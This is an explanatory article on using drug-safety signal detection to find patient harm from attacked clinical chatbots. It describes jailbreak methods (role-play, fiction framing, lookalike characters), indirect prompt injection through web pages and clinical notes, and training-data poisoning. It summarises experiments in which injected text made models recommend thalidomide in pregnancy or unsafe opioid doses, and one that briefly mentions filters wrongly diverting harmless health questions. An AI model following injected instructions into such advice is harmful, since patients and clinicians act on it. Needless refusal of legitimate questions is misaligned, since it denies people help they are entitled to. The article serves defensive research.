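# Using drug-safety signal detection to find harm from jailbroken clinical chatbots

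## How drug harms are found after approval, and how jailbreaks make clinical chatbots harmful

Pharmacovigilance is the study of what medicines do to people once they are on sale. Drug regulators collect reports of suspected harm from patients, clinicians and manufacturers, look for products and injuries that appear together more often than expected, and investigate the associations that look real. Clinical chatbots, which use a large language model to give health advice or take part in care, also need monitoring after release. They have safeguards that should block dangerous answers, but people keep finding ways to defeat these safeguards. Whether the regulators' methods could find patients harmed as a result depends on how those methods work for drugs and on what goes wrong when a chatbot is attacked.

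### Why trials miss rare harms

Trials before approval are too small to show everything a drug does. *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance* (Balendran, Benchoufi and colleagues, 2024) puts the usual maximum at about 3,000 participants. If all 3,000 take a drug that causes liver failure in one user in 10,000, the chance of even one case in the trial is about 26%. If two million people then take the drug after approval, about 200 of them will develop liver failure. European drug labels call a side effect "rare" when it affects between one user in 10,000 and one in 1,000, and "very rare" below that, so a trial of ordinary size will usually include no cases of a given "very rare" side effect. At one in 1,000, the trial has a 95% chance of at least one case, but the expected three cases would be weak evidence that the drug was responsible if people also get the condition for other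 reasons.

Trials can also miss harms because they tend to leave out the very young, the old, people with several illnesses and people on other medicines. These are often the patients who take the drug later. The same problem affects medical devices. *National adverse event reporting for medical devices in Israel, 2013–2024* describes pre-market trials with small, carefully selected groups under controlled conditions, and safety problems that emerge only in wider use.

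Thalidomide led governments to set up systems for reporting drug harms. The West German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling it as a sedative in 1957, and pregnant women took it for morning sickness, although nobody had tested it systematically in pregnancy. Thousands of children were born with severely shortened or missing limbs. In late 1961 two doctors working independently, Widukind Lenz in Hamburg and William McBride in Sydney, connected the malformations to the drug, and the company withdrew it in West Germany. Doctors had been seeing affected babies for years, but they had no central office to report them to. Britain started the Yellow Card scheme to collect such reports in 1964, and the World Health Organization began pooling national reports in 1968.

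Thalidomide's harm was easier to notice because the malformation is so rare without the drug that a handful of births was enough to alarm an attentive doctor. Bad advice from a chatbot would more likely lead to an overdose, an untreated infection or a cancer found too late, all of which hospitals already see every day.

### The path of a report

If a man faints a week after starting a new migraine drug, his faint is an adverse event, a bad outcome after use of a product, whether or not the product caused it. The European Medicines Agency's *Reporting suspected side effects* (2026) says that anyone who suspects a side effect should report it, even if the cause is unclear or the package leaflet already lists the effect. In the United States, he can file a report himself through MedWatch, the reporting programme of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). He can also tell his doctor, who may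 file one, or the manufacturer, which has legal duties to pass on such information. European reports go to a database called EudraVigilance. An unsolicited report of this kind is called a spontaneous report.

According to Balendran and colleagues, the form records not only the drug and the reaction but also the dose, the dates of treatment, the batch number, the reason for the prescription, the patient's other medicines, how clinicians managed the reaction, how it ended, and details about the reporter. Coders then translate the report into a fixed vocabulary, the Medical Dictionary for Regulatory Activities (MedDRA). One patient may write that he blacked out, another that she passed out, and a cardiologist may write "syncope". A computer will not count the three together unless they receive the same code. Someone also has to notice when a patient, his doctor and the company have each reported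 the same faint.

Software then screens the reports statistically, comparing the share of this drug's reports that mention fainting with the share among reports for other drugs. A share well above the rest is called disproportionality, and it can produce a signal, which is information that suggests a new, possibly causal link worth investigating. Reviewers then read the individual reports to check whether the timing fits, whether a blood-pressure pill would better explain the faint, whether the fainting stopped when the patient stopped the drug, and whether it returned when he took the drug again. Besides protecting patients, this review can keep a useful drug from being blamed for harm that another drug caused.

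If further review supports the link, the regulator may change the label, ask for more studies or, occasionally, take the drug off the market. Manufacturers also have to write safety reports at set times after approval, so a question that looked settled can reopen as more people take the drug.

This process starts when someone suspects that a particular product caused harm. The screen can compensate for vague reports and the reviewers can discard wrong ones, but neither can find a harm that nobody connected to the drug. For chatbots, this reliance on someone suspecting the product is the weakest point, and how weak it is depends on the kind of attack.

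### Where American reports go now

In the United States, the man's report goes into the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS), which the FDA launched on 11 March 2026. Until then, the agency had processed about 6 million reports a year across seven databases, at a cost of about $37 million a year, according to its launch announcement. AEMS replaced the drug database, known as FAERS, and two databases for animal drugs and animal foods. It also took over the FDA's display of vaccine reports, but the old vaccine system's website, reporting infrastructure and reporting requirements stayed as they were, according to the Association of Immunization Managers' *The FDA's New Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS) Database*. AEMS holds more than 30 million case reports, according to *Safety Profile of Zavegepant in the Treatment of Acute Migraine*, a disproportionality study of one newly marketed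 drug.

The FDA says the new system publishes reports in real time, whereas the old ones did so quarterly. This is true of the public dashboard, but the raw files that researchers need for their own statistical screens still come out as quarterly extracts. Reports published immediately are also unchecked. CIDRAP's *FDA announces AEMS, new adverse-event database to replace VAERS*, a news report from an infectious-disease research centre, noted at the launch that it was unclear how the agency would assess the credibility of claims published this way.

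Device reports matter most for chatbots, because a clinical chatbot that the FDA regulates at all will normally count as a medical device. More than two million device reports a year go into a separate database, MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). The launch announcement said AEMS would absorb MAUDE by the end of May 2026, and Morgan Lewis' *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026), a law firm's briefing for companies, repeated the date, but the move did not happen by then. The FDA's *eMDR System Enhancements*, the notice page for firms that file device reports electronically, scheduled the switch for 27 July, after an outage of several days. MAUDE was still a working source after that date, since a business news service published The Capitol Forum's *Capitol Forum Analysis of July MAUDE Data* (2026) on 18 August. The FDA's *MDR Data Files* page puts the move at some point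 "in 2026", and neither FDA page records its completion. Anyone looking for reports about a chatbot should therefore search MAUDE as well as AEMS.

The move changes where people look, but not the duty to report. According to the FDA's *Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* page, manufacturers must report when they learn of information that reasonably suggests their device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. Hospitals, nursing homes and other "user facilities" have a similar duty for their own patients. Clinicians and patients may report voluntarily. Manufacturers must also report a malfunction that injured nobody if it would be likely to cause death or serious injury if it happened again. That last rule could matter a good deal here, because a chatbot that gives a dangerous answer under attack has arguably malfunctioned in this sense,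 even if the person who read the answer ignored it. It is much less certain whether a company would agree or would say that the user broke the product.

Neither database shows how common a harm is. Reports in AEMS are unverified, many are duplicates, and the FDA warns against using them to calculate rates of occurrence. In MAUDE, one event can generate four records if the hospital, the distributor, the manufacturer and a voluntary reporter each file a report. The FDA's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* lists the reasons that device reports cannot yield an incidence: under-reporting, inaccuracies, no check that the device was at fault, and no information about how often people use it. Without that last item, there is no denominator (the number of people or uses exposed) for calculating a rate from a count of injuries.

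### From a defeated safeguard to an injured patient

A jailbreak is a user input that gets a model to produce output its safeguards should block. Goh, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, describe the usual techniques as role-play, hypothetical framing, and obscure or unusual wording. A user might present a question as research for a novel or as teaching material to get medical advice that the model would otherwise refuse to give. Swapping a few letters for Cyrillic lookalikes can also work, since a filter that detects a dangerous question in ordinary spelling may miss the altered version.

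In prompt injection, an attacker adds instructions to a language model's input that can override the developer's. This is possible because the model receives the developer's instructions, the user's question and any documents it has fetched as text, and it can wrongly treat part of that text as a command. The attacker may type the instructions directly or plant them in a web page, email or file that the chatbot will read later. Goh and colleagues call the planted kind indirect prompt injection. It is probably the more worrying kind for patients, because the person asking the question has done nothing unusual.

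Either attack may yield harmful output, an answer that could injure a patient who acted on it. An adverse event occurs only if the patient reads the answer, believes it, acts on it and is harmed. Laboratory attacks measure how often harmful output appears, while drug-safety databases record injuries, and the number of injuries cannot be inferred from the amount of harmful output alone. Harmful output can lead to injury in three main ways, which leave very different traces.

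In the **user route**, a person defeats the safeguards and is harmed by the answer. For example, someone wants a dose that the chatbot refuses to discuss, finds a wording that gets past the refusal, and takes the dose. The closest parallel in drug safety is a patient harmed by taking a medicine in a way the label forbids, which regulators still count as an adverse event. In principle the evidence is good, because the conversation log records the whole attack. But the user, who is the only person certain to know about the attack, has an obvious reason not to report it and may be unable to if the injury is severe.

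In the **tampered-input route**, a third party interferes with what the chatbot reads, and an unsuspecting patient gets the result. For example, she asks whether two of her medicines are safe together, and the chatbot consults a web page containing hidden instructions and tells her that they are. Goh and colleagues cite experiments by Greshake and colleagues in which instructions planted in web content and emails compromised applications built on language models. The patient would be willing to report the problem, but the answer looked normal to her. If she falls ill, she may blame the medicines or her own body before she thinks of the chatbot. One tampered page can also reach many patients at once, and the attacker can take it down before anyone investigates.

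Jailbreaks can cause harm through clinical notes when a manipulated answer enters a note that a clinician relies on. Goh and colleagues describe how a documentation system could process instructions embedded in imported clinical notes or outside documents. They also cite work by Clusmann and colleagues in which instructions embedded in images made models significantly worse at detecting malignant lesions. Suppose a summary omits a penicillin allergy, a doctor signs it, and a second doctor relies on it to prescribe penicillin a month later. The patient has never used a chatbot and may not know that one was involved. The allergic reaction may well be reported, but in the drug part of the database, as a known reaction to penicillin.

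Goh and colleagues want a clinician to approve any high-impact action, such as a change to a medication list, before the software carries it out. This would help most on the clinical-note route, provided the clinician checks the source rather than just reading a fluent draft. It does not help someone using a chatbot at home with no clinician involved.

Attackers can also corrupt a model before it is deployed, by planting false material in its training data or by editing its parameters. Goh and colleagues warn that hospitals can mistake the resulting damage for an attack on the running system. Before blaming such an attack for a single bad answer, an investigator would have to rule out both earlier tampering and ordinary model error.

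### Algorithmovigilance

In 2021 Embi proposed monitoring medical software as regulators monitor drugs, under the name "algorithmovigilance". The term covers the assessment, monitoring, understanding and prevention of adverse effects from algorithms in health care. Balendran and colleagues developed the proposal into five practices adapted from drug safety.

| Practice | With drugs | What Balendran and colleagues propose for AI |
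|---|---|---|
| Post-approval evaluation | Safety studies in larger, more varied populations over longer periods; periodic safety reports | Tests on data from other times, hospitals and clinical settings; studies of the effect on staff and patients; periodic updates |
| Case reporting | Anyone may report; the form covers patient, drug, reaction and circumstances | Anyone in contact with the system may report; the form adds software version, data processing, connected systems and the sequence of events |
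| Standard vocabulary | MedDRA codes; a common format for sending reports | Shared terms for data, models, training and evaluation |
| Causality assessment | Stopping or restarting the drug; a search for other explanations | Attempts to reproduce the error; removal of components one at a time to find the one at fault; possible retraining |
| Dissemination | Labels and leaflets that list side effects by seriousness and frequency | A similar document for each system, one version for clinicians and one for patients; a public database of known adverse events |

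The paper covers AI in medicine generally, and much of its discussion fits software that reads scans or predicts risk. It traces errors to poor data, bias in the data, faulty acquisition devices, other software, medical treatments and the skill of the operators. It does not include people who want the system to fail. This omission barely affects some of the five practices but is a fundamental problem for others.

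Case reporting transfers best to jailbreaks. A patient can report an injury without knowing whether it was caused by accident or malice. Balendran and colleagues want the form to include the sequence of events, which could include the attacker's text if anyone kept it. They also point out that automatic logs record each step the software took but little about the clinical setting, while a clinician's account covers the setting but few of the software's steps. This matters even more for chatbots. An investigator of a jailbreak needs both records, joined to the same patient. Their suggestion to put non-sensitive reports on open software platforms such as GitHub needs changing. Doing so speeds up the repair of an ordinary bug, but with a jailbreak it could give every reader a working attack.

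A standard vocabulary doesn't assume a cause, and needs only some extra terms so that coders can separate answers the chatbot got wrong on its own from those a user forced and those a third party planted. Without those terms, all three would be coded as "incorrect advice", and a sudden rise in planted answers could be missed among ordinary mistakes.

Post-approval evaluation, on the other hand, largely assumes that faults are accidental. Testing a model on another hospital's data shows whether it fails on the kinds of patient that hospital sees. Attackers write their inputs to make the model fail, so data drawn from a patient population won't include them. A model could do well in fifty hospitals and still be jailbroken by one paragraph of role-play. Evaluators would also need to test the model with deliberate attacks, and repeat those tests as the attacks change.

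Causality assessment has a similar but milder problem. Rerunning a case to see whether the error recurs is a sound idea for jailbreaks, perhaps sounder than restarting a drug in a patient who has already reacted badly to it. But it works only if the conditions that produced the error can still be recreated. An attacker may have edited the web page since, or the developer may have changed the model. Balendran and colleagues note that AI systems are far easier to update than drugs, and for that reason doubt whether programmes like MedWatch are enough. If the page or the model has changed, a failure to reproduce the answer is weak evidence of what the patient saw.

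Dissemination depends more than any other step on the assumption that harm is accidental. A drug label can call a side effect "rare" because its frequency in similar patients stays roughly the same from year to year and does not rise when people read about it. Neither is true of a jailbreak, whose frequency depends on how many people know the wording and want to use it. A precise public warning can raise both numbers. Clinicians and patients still need to know that a product has given dangerous answers, and about which conditions and medicines, but the exact input that produced them should go to the developer and the regulator first.

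## Experiments that attack medical chatbots

Most of what researchers know about attacks on clinical chatbots comes from experiments in which no real patient reads the chatbot's answers. Researchers invent a patient, write a consultation, run it with and without an attack, and count the dangerous answers.

### Tampering with a simulated consultation

Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, wrote 12 consultations. Each began with the patient's complaint, followed by the model's main recommendation, a question about safety and some follow-up advice. In the attacked version, they added text to the patient's message before the model received it. A patient would see nothing odd in what she had typed, so the design matches the tampered-input route.

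The added text pushed the model towards a particular bad recommendation. In some scenarios this was red ginseng for diabetes, cancer or bleeding from the bowel. In others it was the opioid oxycodone for a cough or a headache, or a painkiller that can be fatal when taken with the patient's antidepressant. In two scenarios it was thalidomide or methotrexate, which cause birth defects, for pregnant women.

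The main experiment used three small, cheap models: GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku. Each model went through each scenario three times with the attack and three times without, giving 108 attacked dialogues and 108 controls. At the main recommendation, the models gave unsafe advice in 102 of the attacked dialogues (94.4%) and 4 of the controls (3.7%), although the paper's breakdown by scenario type accounts for only one of those four. Under attack, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini gave unsafe advice every time, and Claude 3 Haiku gave it in 30 of 36 dialogues.

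The patient then asked whether the treatment was safe, which gave the model a chance to correct itself. The bad advice persisted at this follow-up turn in 75 of the 108 attacked dialogues (69.4%). Claude 3 Haiku kept it in 14 of 36 dialogues, less often than the other two models.

| Type of scenario | Unsafe advice at the main recommendation | Unsafe advice at the follow-up turn |
|---|---|---|
| Red ginseng | 45 of 45 | 41 of 45 |
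| Opioids | 33 of 36 | 18 of 36 |
| Dangerous combination with an antidepressant | 9 of 9 | 5 of 9 |
| Drugs that cause birth defects | 15 of 18 | 11 of 18 |

Ginseng worked best for the attacker. Lee and colleagues suggest that because there is some weak evidence for ginseng, recommending it doesn't set off safeguards that would react to a banned drug. Harm from ginseng would also be the hardest for a reporting system to detect. If a man with diabetes takes it in place of effective treatment and gets worse, his case looks like any other case of worsening diabetes. Doctors would notice the malformations that thalidomide causes. Thalidomide is also harder to get, since anyone can buy ginseng in a shop but American pharmacies dispense thalidomide only under a restricted programme, so a pregnant woman whose chatbot recommended it would have trouble getting any.

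In October 2025 the researchers tested a refined version of the attack on three of the strongest models then on sale, using the thalidomide scenario. GPT-5 recommended the drug in 5 of 5 runs, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 5 of 5, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 4 of 5. None recommended it in the control runs. The samples are small, and 5 of 5 is compatible with a true success rate as low as about 48%, but they show that the attack could make a leading model of 2025 commit one of the best-known errors in medicine.

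These experiments do not establish how often such attacks happen in actual use. In the main experiment, the researchers inserted an attack into half of the dialogues. The effect of attack frequency can be shown with an example in which every figure except the experiment's 94.4% success rate is invented. Suppose a chatbot holds ten million conversations about treatment, a tenth of the patients who get a harmful answer act on it, and a third of those are injured. Attacks on one conversation in 100,000 would then lead to about 3 injuries, and attacks on one in 1,000 would lead to about 300.

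Chang, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) make a broader criticism in *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*. They reviewed 33 studies that tried to make medical language models fail, and judged that only 11 used situations that could plausibly arise in clinical work. They classed an earlier version of Lee and colleagues' experiment as implausible because it depended on deceiving the model, and they do not think evidence of this kind can support conclusions about deployed systems. Their criticism is fair as it applies to how often such attacks happen. But they judge plausibility by whether a practising clinician might ask such a thing. Clinicians have little reason to sabotage their own software, whereas outsiders may have one, so an attack can happen even if it is absent from routine practice.

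### How far the results apply to newer models

The six models that Lee and colleagues tested are all old by the standards of late 2026, but newer models are not reliably harder to attack. In *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) gave several generations of model malicious instructions along with real, anonymised hospital notes. GPT-4o was no harder to attack than GPT-4, and Llama 3.3 was easier to attack than the Llama 2 models. PMC-Llama, a medical model, was hard to attack with instructions, apparently because it was bad at following any instructions. If so, the ability to follow instructions, which helps make a model useful, also makes it easier to misdirect.

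Studies of more recent models mostly address other questions. In *TAF-MED*, Jamil and Schmitt (2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.3, but used ordinary follow-up questions instead of attacks. *Safety-Filter Fallback on Consumer Health Questions* covers Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, and examines the opposite fault, in which filters divert harmless health questions to a different model. *Evaluating DeepSeek in Real-World Clinical Scenarios on Performance and Safeguards* included simulated attacks and found every model it tested substantially vulnerable, but its best performers were DeepSeek-R1 and a version of GPT-4o. None of the three repeats the tampering test, so it is an open question whether thalidomide would still get through on the models people use in December 2026.

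### Six consumer platforms

The chatbot apps that patients use have filters that a bare model may lack. In *Cross-Sectional Evaluation of Medical Disinformation Safeguards in Consumer-Facing Large Language Model Platforms*, Modi, Alex and colleagues (2026) tested six of these products through their public interfaces between 27 and 30 November 2025. They asked each one 90 times for disinformation on six topics, such as the claims that vaccines cause autism and that an alkaline diet cures cancer. A third of the prompts were direct requests, a third involved a character, and a third set the request in fiction. They counted an answer as disinformation only if it presented the false claim as fact, with no correction or disclaimer.

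| Platform and model | Direct requests (of 30) | With a character (of 30) | As fiction (of 30) | Total (of 90) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok (Grok 4) | 19 | 10 | 25 | 54 |
| Gemini (Gemini 3.0 Pro) | 0 | 30 | 28 | 58 |
| Copilot (GPT-5) | 14 | 21 | 25 | 60 |
| Meta AI (Llama 4) | 14 | 28 | 24 | 66 |

ChatGPT and Claude refused or corrected the claim every time, so these attacks do not always succeed. Gemini refused every direct request but produced disinformation for 58 of the 60 indirect ones. A tester who used only direct requests would have rated Gemini the same as ChatGPT.

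Both experiments tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, within about two months of each other. It produced no disinformation in Modi and colleagues' 90 attempts, but it recommended thalidomide in four of Lee and colleagues' five runs. Modi and colleagues used the consumer website, and their user openly asked for something false. In the thalidomide test, the patient asked an honest question and a third party corrupted it. A model can evidently be good at refusing a dishonest user but poor at protecting an honest one, so a safety score from one kind of attack is weak evidence of how the model handles the other.

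Copilot and ChatGPT both ran on OpenAI models, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, yet one produced 60 pieces of disinformation and the other none. The difference may come from the model version or from the safeguards each company added. An injury report that named only the model's maker would not distinguish the two chatbots. The date also matters, because when an earlier team asked direct questions from the same test in 2023, Copilot refused them all and ChatGPT did not.

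The people at risk in this experiment are also different, because whoever asks a chatbot for an article claiming that sunscreen causes cancer probably wants others to read it. A reader who gives up sunscreen and develops melanoma years later may never have used the chatbot, and so would have no reason to name it in a report.

### Doctronic

In March 2026 the security company Mindgard, which sells tools for testing AI systems, published an attack on a chatbot that was already giving medical advice to the public. The chatbot belongs to Doctronic, a telehealth company whose software also renews prescriptions in a Utah pilot. According to Axios' *Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds*, the researchers got it to accept the false claim that the authorities had suspended COVID-19 vaccines. It also gave the standard OxyContin dose as 30 milligrams every 12 hours, three times the usual level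 for most adults, and described methamphetamine as an "unrestricted therapeutic". Mindgard's chief product officer said such systems were some of the easiest things he had ever broken.

According to Mindgard, it wrote to Doctronic's support team on 23 January and received an automated notice on 25 January that the issue was resolved. It wrote again on 27 January to say that the flaws remained and that it planned to go public. The ticket was closed again on 29 January.

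In this small example, a report of dangerous output reached the manufacturer and went no further. A patient with a vague suspicion would be easier to turn away than these reporters, who were professionals who could reproduce the fault and knew exactly which product had produced it.

Doctronic replied that the findings posed no real risk to patients. It excludes controlled drugs such as OxyContin from all its programmes, regardless of what is said in a conversation, and outside Utah a licensed physician reviews each prescription before authorising it. MedCity News' *The Saga of Utah's Rx Refill Bot* also reports the company's statement that the Utah system is structured differently from the public chatbot. It can only renew medicines the patient already takes, from a fixed list of 190, and it cannot change a dose. Mindgard said it could neither prove nor disprove that a separate version existed.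 Doctronic's co-chief executive Matt Pavelle also pointed out that the unsafe text came from a single session and did not affect other users.

The reply is fairly convincing as a defence of the prescribing system. A chatbot's statement that it will triple a dose doesn't change the prescription, and the checks sit outside the conversation, where the attacker's text can't reach them. The reply is less convincing about advice, because someone who already has OxyContin at home needs no prescription to take three times as much. But the person who reads the false dose in this attack is the same person who planted the false information, so the most likely victim is a user who wanted the chatbot's permission. Axios adds that a manipulated session could distort a medical summary, which could cause harm through clinical notes.

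### Harmful answers without an attack

In Lee and colleagues' experiment, the models sometimes gave poor advice about opioids even in the control dialogues, which were not attacked. Only 1 of the 36 control dialogues in the opioid scenarios contained unsafe advice at the main recommendation, but 10 of 36 (27.8%) contained mildly inappropriate advice by the follow-up turn. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the legitimate use of opioids in pain treatment, which would have appeared in the models' training data.

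This background rate of bad advice makes attacks harder to find. At the same follow-up turn, half of the attacked opioid dialogues contained bad advice, which was less than double the rate without an attack. In the experiment, 18 of the 28 bad answers came from attacked dialogues, because the researchers had attacked half of the dialogues. If attackers instead reached one conversation in 1,000 and the two rates stayed the same, fewer than one bad answer in 500 would come from an attack. An investigator who assumed that an inappropriate opioid recommendation came from a jailbreak would then nearly always be wrong.

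How much the background matters depends on the kind of harm. Yang and colleagues recorded what GPT-4o recommended from the same hospital notes with and without malicious instructions:

| What GPT-4o recommended | Without an attack | With an attack |
|---|---|---|
| A dangerous combination of drugs | 1.0% | 61.2% |
| A CT scan | 64.2% | 90.1% |
| Vaccination | 88.1% | 6.5% |

The attack made the model recommend dangerous drug combinations about 60 times as often, an increase that could be detectable even if only a small share of conversations were affected. It made the model recommend CT scans 1.4 times as often. That increase would be harder to detect because the model already recommended a scan for nearly two in three patients, and no single scan would look suspicious. The vaccine result would also be hard to detect because the harmful output is a missing recommendation, and patients seldom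 report advice they did not get.

Other tests without an attack give much higher rates of unsafe answers, largely because they ask riskier questions. In *MultiTurnPSB*, Sheoran and Hao (2026) put 466 questions about risky subjects to two models from 2025. On the first answer, GPT-4.1-mini was unsafe 34.8% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 31.8%, a difference that chance could easily explain. After three further messages from a simulated attacker, GPT-4.1-mini's rate had risen to 78.8% and Claude's had fallen to 4.1%. A model's background rate therefore does not predict how it will behave under attack.

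*What the model knows but does not say* (Hauke, Clusmann and colleagues, 2026) cites an evaluation of 31 models on 100 real consultations between primary-care doctors and specialists, in which the models' answers had the potential for severe harm in up to 22% of cases.

Jamil and Schmitt's experiment makes it hard to distinguish an attack from the background of ordinary use. In their 500 scenarios, a user with a serious condition, such as a dental abscess with a swollen face, says he will treat himself and asks what to take. He then asks two more questions, which the researchers fixed in advance and which any worried person might ask, such as what doctors normally use. The eight models gave unsafe guidance in 26.4% of first answers, and 71.6% of conversations contained at least one unsafe answer. The share of conversations with an unsafe answer ranged from 35.6% for Grok 4.3 to 97.2% for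 Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The definition of "unsafe" was strict. An answer that named the usual antibiotic counted as unsafe even if it also told the user to go to hospital, so many of these answers may have been medically accurate. Jamil and Schmitt say their rates measure vulnerability under their own protocol, not how often such exchanges happen or whether they hurt anyone. Even so, their user gets past a refusal by rewording his request, as a jailbreak does, and he may not realize it. If he were harmed, a coder who had to choose between "the chatbot's own mistake" and "the user forced it" could justify either.

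### Would anyone notice?

Lee and colleagues argue that developers should concentrate first on identifying and blocking the injection itself. They say filtering recommendations afterwards is a poor main defence because an injected recommendation is hard to tell from the model's normal behaviour. They also recommend output monitoring and audits by hospitals as further layers of defence.

Their experiment did not test whether a reader could spot the bad advice, because no clinician took part in the dialogues. Later work did test this, and it mostly supports them. Hauke and colleagues report that two physicians flagged almost none of the answers from which an attack had removed the patient's diagnoses.

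*Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence* (Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment on how doctors respond to manipulated advice. In it, 225 physicians working in neurocritical care, from 42 countries, made decisions on anonymised cases from that field with help from an AI model. Each physician used the same model under two sets of hidden instructions, one steering towards the correct options and the other towards harmful ones. The share of targeted decisions that were harmful was 2% with the helpful instructions and 49% with the hostile ones, while the share of correct decisions fell from 83% to 25%. Experience did not clearly protect physicians from being misled.

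Of these experiments, this one comes closest to showing injury, because trained people acted on the harmful output. It doesn't show harm to a patient, and the researchers gave the model its hostile instructions themselves, so the results don't show how easily an outsider could do the same. For a reporting system, the most important finding is that 141 of the 190 physicians who made at least one harmful decision with the hostile model reported nothing unusual about it. Only two physicians said they suspected systematic steering or manipulation. The physicians in the study were specialists working in their own field, and a patient at home would presumably do worse.

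All this strongly supports Lee and colleagues if detection means judging one answer at a time. Drug regulators handle the same difficulty by comparing many reports at once. If a chatbot steered a hundred patients towards ginseng, their reports might likewise stand out together even if every answer looked ordinary. The reports would have to name the chatbot, and there would have to be enough of them to stand out from the bad advice it gives without an attack.

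## The statistics of signal detection, applied to chatbot reports

Drug regulators count reports in a two-by-two table to find patterns that can't be seen in any single report. In a hypothetical example, a regulator holds 20,000 reports about clinical chatbots, each naming one software version and one complaint. Version A accounts for 1,200 of the reports, and 18 of those describe dangerous dosing advice.

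| | Dangerous dosing advice | Other complaints | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 18 | 1,182 | 1,200 |
| All other versions | 94 | 18,706 | 18,800 |
| Total | 112 | 19,888 | 20,000 |

Dosing advice makes up 1.5% of version A's reports and 0.5% of everyone else's. Dividing one share by the other gives the proportional reporting ratio (PRR). With a and b for the two counts in version A's row, and c and d for the two counts below them:

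PRR = [a ÷ (a + b)] ÷ [c ÷ (c + d)] = 0.015 ÷ 0.005 = 3.0

The reporting odds ratio (ROR) does the same with odds, meaning the number of dosing reports for each report about something else:

ROR = (a × d) ÷ (b × c) = (18 × 18,706) ÷ (1,182 × 94) = 3.03

The PRR and the ROR nearly agree here because dosing advice is a small part of all reports.

Eighteen reports could be a run of bad luck, so analysts put an interval around the ratio. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Drug spectrum and disproportionality signals for diabetes insipidus in FAERS*, a study of drugs reported with a rare disorder of water balance, use the standard formula:

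95% interval = exp[ln(ROR) ± 1.96 × √(1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d)]

For version A, this interval runs from 1.82 to 5.03. The smallest count, the 18 dosing reports, contributes 83% of the sum under the square root, while the 18,706 unrelated reports contribute less than 0.1%, so even a huge database can produce an imprecise estimate for a rare complaint.

The information component (IC) is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of observed to expected reports. If version and complaint were unrelated, version A would be expected to have 1,200 × 112 ÷ 20,000 = 6.72 of the 112 dosing reports. It has 18, which is 2.68 times as many, so its IC is 1.42. An IC of 0 means as many reports as expected, 1 means twice as many and 2 means four times as many.

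This expected count is a rough substitute for one from a control group. Tan, Markatou and Chakraborty (2026) point out in *A Review of Statistical Methods for Spontaneous Reporting System Data Mining* that a drug-safety database contains no people who took no drug, so reports about other drugs have to serve as the control. In the chatbot example, reports about other versions fill that role, so the method only compares chatbots with each other. Adding reports about pacemakers and hip implants would not help, because implants give no dosing advice and nearly every chatbot version would look alarming by comparison.

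### Small counts and shrinkage

The ratio of observed to expected reports is unreliable when the expected count is tiny. Suppose one version has a single report of advice to stop taking insulin, against an expected count of 0.01 from the table, and another version has 100 such reports against an expected count of 1. Both ratios are 100, but the first depends on one report that may be a mistake.

Shrinkage pulls a ratio towards 1, most strongly where there is least evidence. *Cardiovascular Toxicities of Ibrutinib*, a study of a blood-cancer drug, uses a simple version that adds 0.5 to both the observed and the expected count. The ratio for the single insulin report is then 1.5 ÷ 0.51, or about 2.9, while the ratio for the 100 reports is 100.5 ÷ 1.5, or 67. Version A's IC falls only slightly, from 1.42 to 1.36.

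William DuMouchel's gamma-Poisson shrinker uses the data to estimate how strongly to shrink each pair's ratio of observed to expected reports. It treats the observed count N as a Poisson variable (the usual model for counts of independent events) with mean λE, where E is the expected count and λ is the underlying reporting ratio for that pair. The method starts by assuming that λ comes from a mixture of two gamma distributions. One might cover the many ordinary pairs with ratios near 1, and the other the few with high ratios. The analyst estimates the shape of this mixture from the observed and expected counts, as *A Nonparametric Bayesian Local-Global Model for Enhanced Adverse Event Signal Detection* (2025) explains. Combining the mixture with the pair's own count gives a distribution of plausible values for λ, and the geometric mean of that distribution is the empirical Bayes geometric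 mean, or EBGM, described in *Advances in Ontology-Based Mining of Adverse Drug Reactions* (2025).

Li and colleagues use a simpler form with one gamma distribution, whose parameters are α and β. The average of λ given the data is then (N + α) ÷ (E + β). Setting α and β to a half gives the add-a-half rule, so that rule is a special case of the more elaborate method. With that setting, version A's EBGM is 2.49.

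*Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* (Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues, 2024) lists the usual thresholds. The table applies them to version A, using the add-a-half setting for the two shrunken measures.

| Measure | Usual threshold | Version A | Over the threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRR | At least 3 reports, PRR of 2 or more, chi-square of 4 or more | 18 reports, 3.0, 18.5 | Yes |
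| ROR | At least 3 reports, lower end of 95% interval above 1 | 18 reports, lower end 1.82 | Yes |
| IC | Lower end of 95% interval above 0 | Lower end 0.61 | Yes |
| EBGM | Lower end of 90% interval 2 or more | Lower end 1.67 | No |

The chi-square statistic measures how far the counts in the table differ from those expected if version and complaint were unrelated. It is calculated here with Yates's correction for small counts. Some analysts require five reports instead of three.

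Version A fails the EBGM test because that test has a higher threshold. Even without shrinkage, the lower end of Version A's interval would be only about 1.7. Real drugs also fail this test more often than the others. Of the 50 drugs that Li and colleagues found most often in reports of the disorder they studied, 47 passed the ROR test, 40 the IC test and 32 the EBGM test. *Real-world pharmacovigilance of drug-related bone metabolism disorders* adds that the values of these measures are not directly comparable, so an IC of 1.42 is not "weaker" than an ROR of 3.03.

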